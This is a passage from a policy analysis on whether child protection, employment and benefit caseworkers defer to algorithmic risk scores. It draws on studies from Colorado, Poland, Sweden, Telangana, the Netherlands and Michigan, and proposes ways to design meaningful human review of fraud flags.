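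Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the tool complement each other. Their trial supports this when workers using the tool are compared with workers alone. The comparison with the score alone is weaker evidence, since it shows only that a score-based rule, given generous assumptions, did not clearly do better than workers using the tool. It also assumes that every investigation helps by the same amount. The results on who would be investigated are firmer because they don't depend on assumptions about benefits. Relying on the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool.

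The researchers also considered an automatic trigger for investigating every child with a score of 20. In the comparison group, children with that score whom workers chose not to investigate later suffered much more harm than average, so a trigger might have helped them. Once teams could see the scores, most of that excess harm disappeared, even though the teams left as many of these children uninvestigated. A trigger would then have increased investigations by a fifth for little apparent gain.

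### What teams said about the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports, held soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Only some of the reports went to teams with access to the score. Those teams discussed each family before opening the score, so the transcripts show whether it changed their minds.

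The team seldom deferred to the score. If a very high or very low score matched their view, members welcomed it and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. They said that it gave too much weight to old problems or to alcohol, or that it could not account for a family already seeing a social worker. Some of these explanations were guesses, because few staff knew how the model worked.

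Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided against investigating an unclear report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and looked again at the child's cuts. In the other, a child with an open case scored 20 after a report of sexual abuse, and the team asked the colleagues on that case to add the new allegation. Both changes seem sensible, since the teams went back to the evidence after seeing the score. But two out of 207 understates how often scores changed decisions, because many of the teams never saw a score.

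The researchers also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their sample was small. Their estimate doesn't rule out that a child who scores 20 has three times the odds of being investigated as a child who scores 1. The staff knew that the researchers were filming them, which may have made them more careful to give reasons.

In the transcripts, teams never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. If the team and the model both rely too heavily on a family's old records, a matching score can end the discussion when someone should challenge that judgment. Counting how often workers defer to a score would miss this problem, because nobody changes their mind.

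Staff also talked only about the score from 1 to 20 and ignored the percentage beside it. A score of 20 means that a case ranks in roughly the top twentieth for predicted risk. In Douglas County, a child with that score had a 35 percent predicted chance of entering foster care within two years, so someone who read 20 out of 20 as near certainty would greatly overestimate the risk.

The recordings came from a randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. The trial assigned access to the scores by team instead of by household, so a family could come before a team with the score one month and a team without it the next. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to close low-risk ones. This could be mild deference, or high scores may have drawn attention to real dangers. Either way, the tool led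 to some additional investigations without reducing investigations of low-scoring families.

### How a score can help people who don't follow it

Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced injuries even though teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. This is probably because the teams chose different children to investigate from among those with similar scores.

Suppose two families both score 17 and the county can visit only one. Without the tool, a team might spend most of its discussion piecing together old reports and choose the family with the thicker file. With the tool, the team already knows that both histories are worrying and can concentrate on the new reports. A teacher describes an untidy home in one, while the other concerns a toddler who has a burn and has just moved in with a different parent. The team visits the toddler's family. It still investigates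 half of the families who score 17, but it has picked the child in more danger.

Several of the trial's findings fit this account. Investigators, who were not shown the score, found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool and 6 percent when teams did not. Children whom teams did not send investigators to also tended to suffer less harm afterwards when teams had the tool, though this difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The gains came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

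Evidence about what teams discussed is weaker. When teams had the tool, their notes mentioned siblings or custody about 4 percentage points more often, and used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", about 4 points more often. But Grimon and Mills chose these words after broader searches of the text had found no pattern. The score may have helped mainly by reminding teams to think about family history, in which case a good checklist might provide some of the same benefit.

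The places also used their scores differently:

| | Allegheny County | Grimon and Mills's county | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A screener recommends and a supervisor decides | A team, unanimously | A team, by consensus |
| When people see the score | After entering the report | During the discussion | After a first discussion |
| Rules on using it | Investigation is the default at the highest scores | Consulting it is voluntary | Teams must consult it but need not follow it |
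| Training | Three hours on how the model works and how well it predicts | Practice examples of when not to follow the score | Three hours, but little on how the model works |
| Effect on high-scoring cases | More investigations after the launch | No increase in investigations | Slightly more investigations in the trial |

Three places are too few to show which difference between them mattered. Scores influenced screeners more in Allegheny, probably in part because a screener who disagreed with the default needed a supervisor's consent. Timing may matter too. Douglas County's teams had usually made up their minds before they opened the score, which protects against deference but gives the tool less chance to improve the discussion. In the other Colorado county, teams saw the score while they could still decide what to look up next. Their training also included the case of a child with a long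 history whose current report gave no legal ground for an investigation, so they had practised disagreeing with a high score.

### What does not carry over to benefit fraud

Child protection screeners have a reason besides the score to look at a family, because someone has just reported a specific concern. The models in these studies did not use that concern, so screeners could weigh it against the score as new evidence. A fraud reviewer often opens a file only because a model flagged it. If the file contains little beyond the data the model used, the reviewer has much less basis for disagreeing with the model. Grimon and Mills also note that the law requires evidence other than the algorithm before the county they studied can investigate, a protection that many benefit claimants lack.

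The consequences of mistakes also differ between child protection and fraud review. An investigation can protect a child or bring a family help, which is how the Colorado tool could reduce injuries, but a claimant who is entitled to the benefit gains nothing from a fraud inquiry. Child protection staff may also have good reason to check a high score they doubt, because missing abuse can be fatal. A fraud reviewer who copied that caution would uphold many false flags to prevent losses that are mostly financial.

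Child protection agencies have a limited number of investigators. In both Allegheny and the county Grimon and Mills studied, the tool changed which families investigators visited but hardly changed how many. A benefit agency that suspends payments by software has no such limit, so a new model could greatly increase the number of people whose payments are suspended, even if reviewers use it as carefully as the Colorado teams did.

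These studies also provide almost no evidence on how long scrutiny should last. They examine the decision to start an investigation, and in Grimon and Mills's county, investigators did not have access to the tool. A fraud investigator who knows that a model scored someone as high-risk might find it harder to close the case after several uneventful weeks, but none of these studies tested that.

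## Whether benefits and employment caseworkers defer to scores

Staff in job centres and benefit offices often have less information to weigh against a score than child protection screeners do. In some places they have accepted the computer's result almost every time, while in others they have rejected more than half of one type of recommendation, so a general tendency to trust computers can't explain both patterns.

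### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of data. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work, and the rest came from an interview that a counsellor conducted at the computer. The questions sounded open, but the counsellor had to fit each answer into a fixed list, such as the 22 entries for the main obstacle to returning to work.

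The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The first profile, for people likely to find work quickly, covered at most 5 percent. About two thirds were in the second, which gave access to the widest range of help. The third covered about 30 percent, including many people with a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction. Job centres offered people in this profile little in practice.

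Counsellors formally had the final say, and the software asked them to accept or refuse each result. Early statistics show they refused just under 1 in 100. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mainly to lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned the decision. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

Counsellors probably did not agree with 99 of every 100 profiling results, even if the profiles were right that often. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

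In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found from interviews, documents and statistics that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm's results even though they were critical of it, partly because of policy and the way the job centres were organised. Training on the limits of algorithms would help a counsellor who trusts the score too much, but one who privately disagrees with it and fears a supervisor already knows those limits and needs a different remedy.

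The counsellor's refusal mattered because unemployed people had no right to challenge the result or demand human intervention. They also knew little about how the system worked. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an earlier article by the same two researchers, reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices to prevent abuse. Someone who mentioned a bad back in passing could not know whether it would count against them.

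Poland's state auditor concluded that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The government then abolished it.

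### Telangana's household records

In the Indian state of Telangana, officials rejected people because of a data match. The state's Samagra Vedika system links records from many government databases to build a profile of each household, and officials use it to check who qualifies for subsidised food. In 2024, Al Jazeera reported the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad whose family had lost its ration card. The system had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner with a similar name.

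According to Al Jazeera, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications. The system can't account for all of these, because the state began using it only in about 2016. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify the cancellations in the field. By July, officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 requests they had received and found 15,471 households eligible, or 7.5 percent of those processed.

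That percentage is a poor measure of the system's error rate because it covers only families who asked for a review, often years after losing their cards, when their circumstances might have changed. The state was also checking its own decisions. Still, if the same percentage applied to all the requests, about 37,000 households would have been eligible.

Telangana's officials could have learned of many errors by asking the applicant or visiting the home. Instead, families had to prove that the records were wrong, and not owning a car is hard to prove. The reported cases show that officials sometimes believed the record over the applicant, but not how often they did the opposite, because a family that kept its card despite a false match had no reason to contact a journalist.

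### Swedish caseworkers who disagreed

Swedish employment caseworkers departed from their tool's advice much more often. Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about jobseekers who became unemployed in 2022. The tool used 26 inputs to predict whether a person would find work within six months, then recommended either searching alone or joining a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it. They also met the jobseeker remotely and had the answers to 11 standard questions.

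On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 percent of cases, but the rate depended heavily on what the tool had recommended:

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Caseworker chose the other option |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search alone | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| Join a programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |

An agreement rate of 86.5 percent is weak evidence of heavy reliance on the tool, because both the tool and the caseworkers left most people to search for work alone. If caseworkers had ignored the tool and picked the same number of people for programmes at random, they would still have agreed with it about 80 percent of the time.

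The rules may partly explain the difference between the two rates. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance, the coaching programme that private firms ran. To move someone from that programme to searching alone, they only had to record a reason, although the agency strongly advised against such moves.

Some of these departures had reasons other than disagreement with the prediction. When caseworkers kept someone out of job search assistance, the reason they recorded most often (1,164 cases) was that the person already had some work or would start a job soon. In another 448 cases, the jobseeker was ineligible because they were on a company's board. Rambjer also inferred many decisions from whether the person started a programme within three months, so some apparent overrides may be cases where the person never took up their place.

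On average, the caseworkers' changes did not help. Among people left to search alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had chosen the same number of people by the tool's ranking. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the tool on this measure, though 71 percent did better than random selection. Across all jobseekers, an average rate of overrides was associated with 1.4 percentage points lower full-time employment after six months, compared with no overrides. After 12 months, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

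The six-month result may be somewhat unfair to the caseworkers, because they placed more people in programmes than the tool recommended, and people in programmes have less time to look for work. But Rambjer found that most of the loss came from which people the caseworkers chose rather than how many.

The tool classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification, and relied heavily on the jobseeker's postcode. The agency replaced it in April 2023 because it performed poorly. Caseworkers therefore had good reason to doubt the tool, but this does not mean they could tell which of its recommendations were wrong.

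Caseworkers' results varied with the reason they gave for leaving someone to search alone. When the reason was a job the person already had or would soon start, the share who found full-time work was 23.5 percentage points above the benchmark, the estimated average if everyone had searched alone. In the 502 cases where the caseworker simply judged that the person had good prospects, the share was 6.8 points above the benchmark. In the 195 cases where the caseworker let the person search alone because they had declined the programme, it was 32 points below. Some of those jobseekers may have had good reasons to decline, and the figures can't show whether the programme would have helped them.

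More experienced caseworkers did no better than less experienced ones. The caseworkers who outperformed the tool overrode it less often, so an agency that simply encouraged more overrides could make its decisions worse.

Swiss caseworkers deferred even less in an older randomised trial that Rambjer describes. An agency gave some of them a statistical tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but they followed it so seldom that their clients' employment did not differ significantly from that of other caseworkers' clients.

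### Changing the input instead of the answer

Caseworkers can also get round a tool without openly rejecting its result. Raso (2017), in *Displacement as Regulation*, studied caseworkers in Ontario Works, a Canadian social assistance programme, as they adapted to new case management software. The software used caseworkers' entries to work out what a person should receive, and was not a risk model. When the result seemed wrong, some caseworkers changed the entries until the software produced the decision they thought right.

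Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Polish counsellors also worked around the profiling system without openly correcting it. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions may have been adjusted to fit what the unemployed person expected. Suppose a man tells his counsellor that he drinks too much and that the local factory has closed. The counsellor knows that mentioning the drinking may put him in the third profile, so she records the factory closure as his main obstacle. The software puts him in the second profile, and she accepts the result.

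This would appear in the log as agreement, although the counsellor chose the outcome. Poland's override rate of under 1 percent therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the profiles, by an unknown amount, and does not by itself show that they deferred to the scores.

Sweden let caseworkers do something similar openly. If they learned something new at the meeting, they could correct the inputs and run the tool again. Among jobseekers whom the tool had first assessed at registration, the recommendation changed in about 5 percent of first meetings. This is better than a secret workaround because the agency can see which inputs were wrong and the file stays accurate.

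A false entry can hurt the person it was meant to help. If an Ontario caseworker recorded a fictitious rent payment to get a family through the winter, a later data match might flag it, and the family would have to explain a statement they never made. Workarounds also favour people whose caseworker happens to know them. Managers who see no overrides may conclude that the software works well.

### Bias that enters after the score

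Human selection can add to the bias of a risk score. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk score to look for students who claimed this grant but still lived at home. The score depended on three factors and was higher for students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. Staff then chose which of the flagged students to investigate with a home visit.

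Audits published in 2024 found that the process indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. The score did not use origin, but students with a non-European background received high scores more often than those of Dutch origin. The audits also found that students with a non-European background were over-represented among those staff selected. The government apologised and later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

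The score had already skewed the list staff chose from, so the share of visits that went to students with a migration background does not by itself show how much staff selection added. Suppose these students make up 25 percent of grant holders, 40 percent of those with high scores and 60 percent of those who get a visit. The score then accounts for the rise from 25 to 40 percent, and staff selection for the rise from 40 to 60. Even the second rise doesn't prove prejudice, because staff might, for example, consider it suspicious when a student lives with an aunt, and so select more students from families in which this is common.

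In Sweden, caseworkers narrowed one gap and opened another. Rambjer compares the share of each group that the tool recommended for a programme with the share that caseworkers placed in one:

| Group | Tool | Caseworkers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Caseworkers cut the gap between immigrants and natives from 9.5 percentage points to 2.6, mainly by placing more natives in programmes. Rambjer finds that the tool favoured immigrants by about 7 points even after allowing for the groups' different job prospects, so the caseworkers were correcting the tool. But the extra places did not help natives find work. Natives whose caseworkers overrode the tool more often were less likely to be employed after six months, and there was no significant difference among immigrants.

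They also turned a small gap in favour of women into a slightly larger one in favour of men. An agency that checked only for ethnic bias would have concluded that its caseworkers made the system fairer. DUO's staff and Sweden's caseworkers both used discretion after an algorithm sorted people, so the direction of its effect has to be measured for each group and each stage.

### Experiments with officials

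Experiments can separate the influence of advice from the merits of a case. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands and published them in 2023. Participants imagined deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with information that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

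In the first study, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The same was true of the 904 participants in the second study, but they were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. The 1,345 civil servants in the third study also followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but the effect of stereotypes did not reappear.

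Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were alert to discrimination because the study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. That is plausible, but the design can't rule out that officials differ from the public or that the earlier effect was a chance result. If they are right, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

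The three studies are good evidence against a special trust in algorithms, but much weaker evidence against deference in general, because people might defer equally to an algorithm and an expert. If a benefit reviewer upheld every flag, that would be just as much of a problem even if they also accepted every tip from a colleague.

In 2023, Friso Selten and two colleagues published an experiment in which just over a hundred Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and were less inclined to follow those that contradicted it. Explaining a recommendation did not make them trust it more.

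These officers would have a low switch rate, since they seldom gave up their own view. That protects people from a faulty score if the officer's intuition is sound. But the score won't correct a fraud investigator who already distrusts young men who live with relatives. A flag on such a man will seem to confirm the suspicion, while a flag on someone else may seem like a computer error.

Danish caseworkers described a similar use of predictions. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from different public services, then interviewed five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers struggled to understand an algorithm that predicted long-term unemployment and were unsure of its value. They saw AI as valuable when it could strengthen their case for getting extra resources from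 managers or assigning a jobseeker to a particular programme. Their opinions suggest that a caseworker may cite a score to support a decision already made, although the study did not observe actual decisions.

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination in a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated and others used one designed to be fair, and participants were equally likely to follow either. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but participants' own biases still influenced what they decided. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

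The professionals may have been careful and still produced this result, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose a system chooses between equally qualified men and women, and picks the man 60 percent of the time. A reviewer who sees ten choices will typically see about six men selected. A fair system would select six or more men in 38 percent of such batches, so the reviewer has little reason to object. Someone who saw a thousand choices would easily notice the bias. Caseworkers can correct errors about individuals, but an agency needs statistics across many cases to find a bias against a group.

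### Which conditions go with deference

*How context matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish system, groups the influences on caseworkers' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research concentrated too much on the limits of human thinking. The field evidence mostly supports this, because the rules and working conditions differed a great deal between places:

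| Place | What disagreeing involved | What staff could learn beyond the output | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Refusing the result and perhaps answering to a supervisor | An interview, squeezed into fixed answers | Almost always accepted it |
| Telangana | Believing the applicant over linked records | The applicant's account, or a home visit | Rejected entitled people |
| Sweden | A written reason or a committee's approval for some changes | A meeting and 11 questions | Departed from it in 13.5% of cases |
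| Ontario | Finding an entry that gave a different result | The caseworker's knowledge of the case | Sometimes changed the entries |

Lack of time is the most obvious reason a caseworker might defer to a score. If a counsellor has ten minutes per person and needs eight for the interview, they may accept the score just because rejecting it takes a little more work.

Penalties, even informal ones, also affect whether caseworkers defer to scores. The Polish counsellors feared questions from a supervisor, and fraud reviewers probably have a similar fear. If a reviewer drops a flag and the claimant later turns out to have hidden a job, the reviewer's name is on the file, whereas most of the harm from upholding a false flag falls on the claimant.

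Information beyond the score gives caseworkers a reason to disagree with it. In Sweden, some of the most successful overrides were based on a fact from the jobseeker, such as a job starting the next month. But officials in Telangana and Michigan could have obtained such facts too, so access to information isn't enough if staff rely on the computer's records instead.

This evidence doesn't show how much each condition contributes. The tools had different purposes and accuracy, and no agency randomly varied caseloads or penalties while keeping everything else the same. Austria might have offered a useful comparison if the jobseeker model at the centre of its litigation had ever gone into regular use. Deference can also change within one office. In child protection, Haim and Vaithianathan found that access to a score had modest effects on decisions and that these effects weakened over time.

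Very little of this evidence concerns fraud investigators. The Polish and Swedish caseworkers were deciding who should get help, and they usually spoke to the person first. The Copenhagen team starts most of its investigations from tips, which shows that investigators need not follow flags, but nobody has measured what its members would have decided without the flags.

The DUO case comes closest to a decision on surveillance, since staff chose whose home to visit, but the audits examined which students they chose, not whether the score had changed anyone's mind. None of these studies measured how a score affects the official who starts covert observation or ongoing account monitoring, or the official who could end it.

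## How to set up a review that can change the outcome

An agency can change working conditions like those that led Polish counsellors to accept almost every profile. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that people under pressure predictably rely too much on risk scores and look for familiar fraud patterns, so agencies should plan for these habits when they design a review.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) offers guidance for American benefit agencies on behalf of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. It advises agencies to ask first whether an algorithm suits the task at all. If one does, reviewers need enough time, the power to overturn its results, tools that show them the relevant information, and continuing training. According to the paper, research doesn't yet show which form of review works best in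 benefits, so anyone designing a review has to use evidence from other fields.

### Which flags reach a person

Software can request a payslip without a person's approval, because on the invented figures used earlier, the request was worthwhile even if only 3 percent of flags were right. Any measure that stops someone's income, involves their neighbours or brings officials into their home should wait for a person's approval. This applies even to the cases with the highest scores, which an agency may be tempted to exempt because they look obvious. The main exception is claims in invented names.

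The number of flagged cases matters as much as the rule. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which new welfare applications its enforcement staff should investigate. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was probably too low for real applicants. In a 2023 pilot, investigations mostly went up, although the city had wanted fewer.

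An agency can avoid this by setting the cut-off so that the model flags only as many cases as staff can examine properly. Some wrong claims will then fall below the cut-off, so staff also need a way to refer cases the model missed, which Amsterdam's income department had.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer could be shown the model's score, the reasons for it, or only the case file. Amsterdam's Smart Check sent enforcement staff applications that the model had labelled as worth investigating and showed which data had led to the label, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The entry doesn't mention showing staff the score.

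Leaving out the score seems sensible, because a reviewer can't verify a number like 0.91 by asking someone. Reasons are more useful if they are verifiable facts. A reviewer who reads "The employer reported wages for March and the claimant reported none" knows whom to ask, whereas "Number of addresses raised the score" only describes the model. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations, and one in which people trusted explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

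Hiding everything about a flag from reviewers protects best against deference to it, as it did for Rotterdam's interviewers. But a reviewer who doesn't know about the employer's report may read a long file without finding the one thing that needs an answer. A data match should therefore come with both records and their dates, while a model's score can stay hidden until the reviewer has read the file.

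### A first judgement before the score

If reviewers are going to see the score, the agency can make them first write down what they would do without it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who received advice from an AI system. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy hard thinking, so an agency can't count on these designs to help the reviewers who most need help.

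In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing its advice were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first made them more attached to their own view but no better at telling good advice from bad. It did not slow them down.

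Green also cites an experiment with Yiling Chen as evidence that it can help for people to commit to a judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice. But in the same work, people judged the algorithm's accuracy poorly and showed racial bias in how they used its advice.

Showing reviewers the score late protects people from wrong scores but loses some of the benefit of accurate ones, as the two Colorado counties also suggested. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are right. Suppose reviewers who must record a judgment before seeing the score clear an extra 10 percent of all 695 flags in the invented caseload, but are no better at telling right flags from wrong ones. They would spare about 48 entitled claimants £500 of harm each, or £24,250 in total before rounding, and miss 21 wrong claims worth £800 each, or £16,800. The harm avoided exceeds the loss because only 30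 percent of these flags are right. If half were right, the extra clearances would do more harm than good. Benefit agencies with imprecise flags should therefore have reviewers record their judgment first, while a child protection team with a well-tested score may have good reason not to.

A reviewer whose queue contains only flagged cases already knows that the algorithm flagged each one. Mixing in some unflagged cases from the agency's random checks makes the reviewer's first judgement more independent.

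### Checking against another source

Reviewers need at least one source that did not help to produce the flag, because reading the file carefully won't reveal an error in the file itself. Michigan's investigators, for example, could not have learned from averaged wages which weeks the roofer worked. The agency should decide in advance which source to use for each type of flag. For a supposed absence abroad, it might be payroll records, which British tax officials stopped checking at the start of their enquiries. For undeclared wages, it is the employer's record of the weeks worked.

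A model's score doesn't identify a particular fact to check, so the reviewer first has to turn it into a question about the claim, such as whether the claimant's savings are really below the limit. If nothing in the file suggests such a question, the reviewer should close the case.

If the outside source is unavailable, the flag remains unverified, and the agency shouldn't treat the missing answer as confirmation.

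### Hearing the claimant

The claimant is often the easiest outside source to consult, and should normally get to answer before the measure starts. Under Michigan's old unemployment system, a person looked at the case only if the claimant appealed to an administrative law judge. Gilman told Michigan Advance (*Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026) that even this review was meaningless because nobody could explain how the system had reached its finding.

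In its letter, the agency should state which records disagree and what would resolve the discrepancy. An honest person has nothing to answer if the letter says only "We are reviewing your entitlement." If someone doesn't reply, the agency should try to reach them another way, since they may just have moved.

Covert observation can't work this way, because a warning would defeat its purpose. But the agency can usually ask the claimant about the contradiction without saying what it might do next. If the answer withstands scrutiny, the agency doesn't need to observe the claimant.

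### Who countersigns

Amsterdam divided the work among three people. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. This gives each person a chance to stop the case, and the person who makes the final decision has not spent time looking for evidence against the applicant.

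Requiring staff to get an extra signature to override the algorithm can make review worse, as Allegheny County did with its screeners for the highest scores. A benefit agency should instead require a second signature to suspend a payment, visit a home or follow someone, but not to clear a case. It can check a sample of cleared cases later.

Requiring two signatures adds little if each person relies on the other to check the case. The countersigner should read the evidence before reading the colleague's conclusion, and should have time set aside for this, because a manager who approves 60 suspensions between meetings can't properly review each one.

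### Reasons for upholding a flag

Upholding a flag is quicker than overriding it if the form asks for reasons only for overrides. If a reviewer has ten minutes for a case and writing a reason takes three, upholding a doubtful flag saves almost a third of that time. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

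Reasons also matter more when a reviewer upholds a flag than when they dismiss it, because someone whose payment continues has nothing to contest. If the payment stops, the person needs to know which fact to dispute, and an official who later considers ending the measure needs to know what it was for. A reason for upholding a flag should therefore name a fact other than the flag itself. "High score" does not meet this standard, and neither does "data match confirmed" if the reviewer confirmed only that the match existed.

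The reasons reviewers give for clearing flags are mainly useful for repairing the system. If reviewers clear 40 flags in one week because the same employer's payroll file was a month out of date, someone should fix the file before it produces another 40. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight to include the power to modify, suspend or end the system's use. An agency could give a named manager that power and require them to decide whether to use it whenever the same reason keeps coming up.

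Staff may start pasting in the same sentence for every case. Short free-text answers and occasional checks against the file probably deter this better than a long form, which busy people will fill in mechanically.

### Which mistakes the agency pays for

A well-designed form can't do much if one kind of mistake costs money and the other doesn't. Michigan's health department recently began using an AI tool to read cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food benefit. Under a 2025 federal law, states have to pay part of the cost of these benefits, depending on their payment error rate. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could check relatively few cases by hand, but with the tool they could scan every case before the money went out and concentrate on those most likely to count as errors.

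The department told Michigan Advance that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision and use the tool to flag discrepancies. That is better than the state's former unemployment system, but the federal error rate doesn't count wrongful rejections. If a caseworker is 80 percent sure that a family qualifies, approving the application carries a 20 percent risk of adding to the error rate, while rejecting it carries none, even though rejection would probably be wrong.

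This can affect even caseworkers who care about applicants, because managers will ask about the errors that cost the state money, and staff will learn which ones those are. Michigan could counter this by having a separate team re-examine a random sample of rejected applications and publishing the share that were wrongly rejected beside the federal error rate. Knezek also spoke of targeting cases "most likely for fraud". The error rate does not measure fraud, so reviewers need to distinguish fraud from error.

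### Ten minutes a flag

Each of these steps takes time, and agencies often buy such tools to save time. Suppose the 695 flags from the invented caseload all arrive in one week. Four reviewers each working six hours a day for five days would have 120 hours in total, or 10.4 minutes per flag.

In ten minutes, a reviewer can read a short file, note a first judgement, look up one outside record and write a sentence. That is enough time to close a case that was obviously flagged by mistake or to send a letter, but not to talk to the claimant, wait for an employer to call back or read medical evidence carefully. A ten-minute review therefore can't justify stopping an established claimant's income, visiting their home, questioning their neighbours or having them followed.

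A proper review takes longer, but not every flag needs one. Suppose the first look takes six minutes and, together with a letter, clears 60 percent of the false flags, the same share the letter alone cleared in the earlier example. Closing each cleared case takes four minutes, and fully reviewing each remaining case takes 45.

| Step | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First look and letter | 695 | 6 | 69.5 |
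| Closing cases that the answers settle | 291 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Full review | 404 | 45 | 303 |
| Total | | | 391.9 |

The agency has four reviewers but needs 13 for this. The four would have 31 hours left for full reviews, enough for 41 of the 404 cases. If the other 363 went ahead without a full review, the agency could still truthfully say that a person had looked at every flag.

It could instead hire more staff, leave some flags unpursued or raise the cut-off. With the same mix of cases, four reviewers could deal properly with about 210 flags a week. But a higher cut-off should make the flags more precise, so a larger share would need a full review and the reviewers could handle somewhat fewer than 210.

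Even a much shorter review has to catch a large share of the false flags to be worth doing. If the £40 review in the earlier example took an hour, a ten-minute review would cost about £7. Assuming that reviewers wrongly cleared 10 percent of the correct flags, they would still have to clear about 40 percent of the false ones, down from about 50 percent, before the agency did better than by ignoring the flags altogether. The required share falls so little because most of the harm comes from suspending people who are entitled to their money.

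A decision about surveillance warrants far more than 45 minutes of review. Half a day of a manager's time would add little to what Swiss insurers already spend on each observation.

### Green's objection

Green doubts that better procedures can fix human oversight. People tend to follow automated systems when they shouldn't and to override them in the wrong cases. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this tendency but doesn't remove it. Green also describes an old paradox of automation, in which an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

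That paradox is weaker for benefit flags than for pure prediction. A reviewer doesn't have to predict better than the model if one phone call can establish whether the claimant worked in March. The paradox is much stronger when the reviewer has only the score and the data behind it, which is roughly the case when reviewers get ten minutes per case and can't call anyone.

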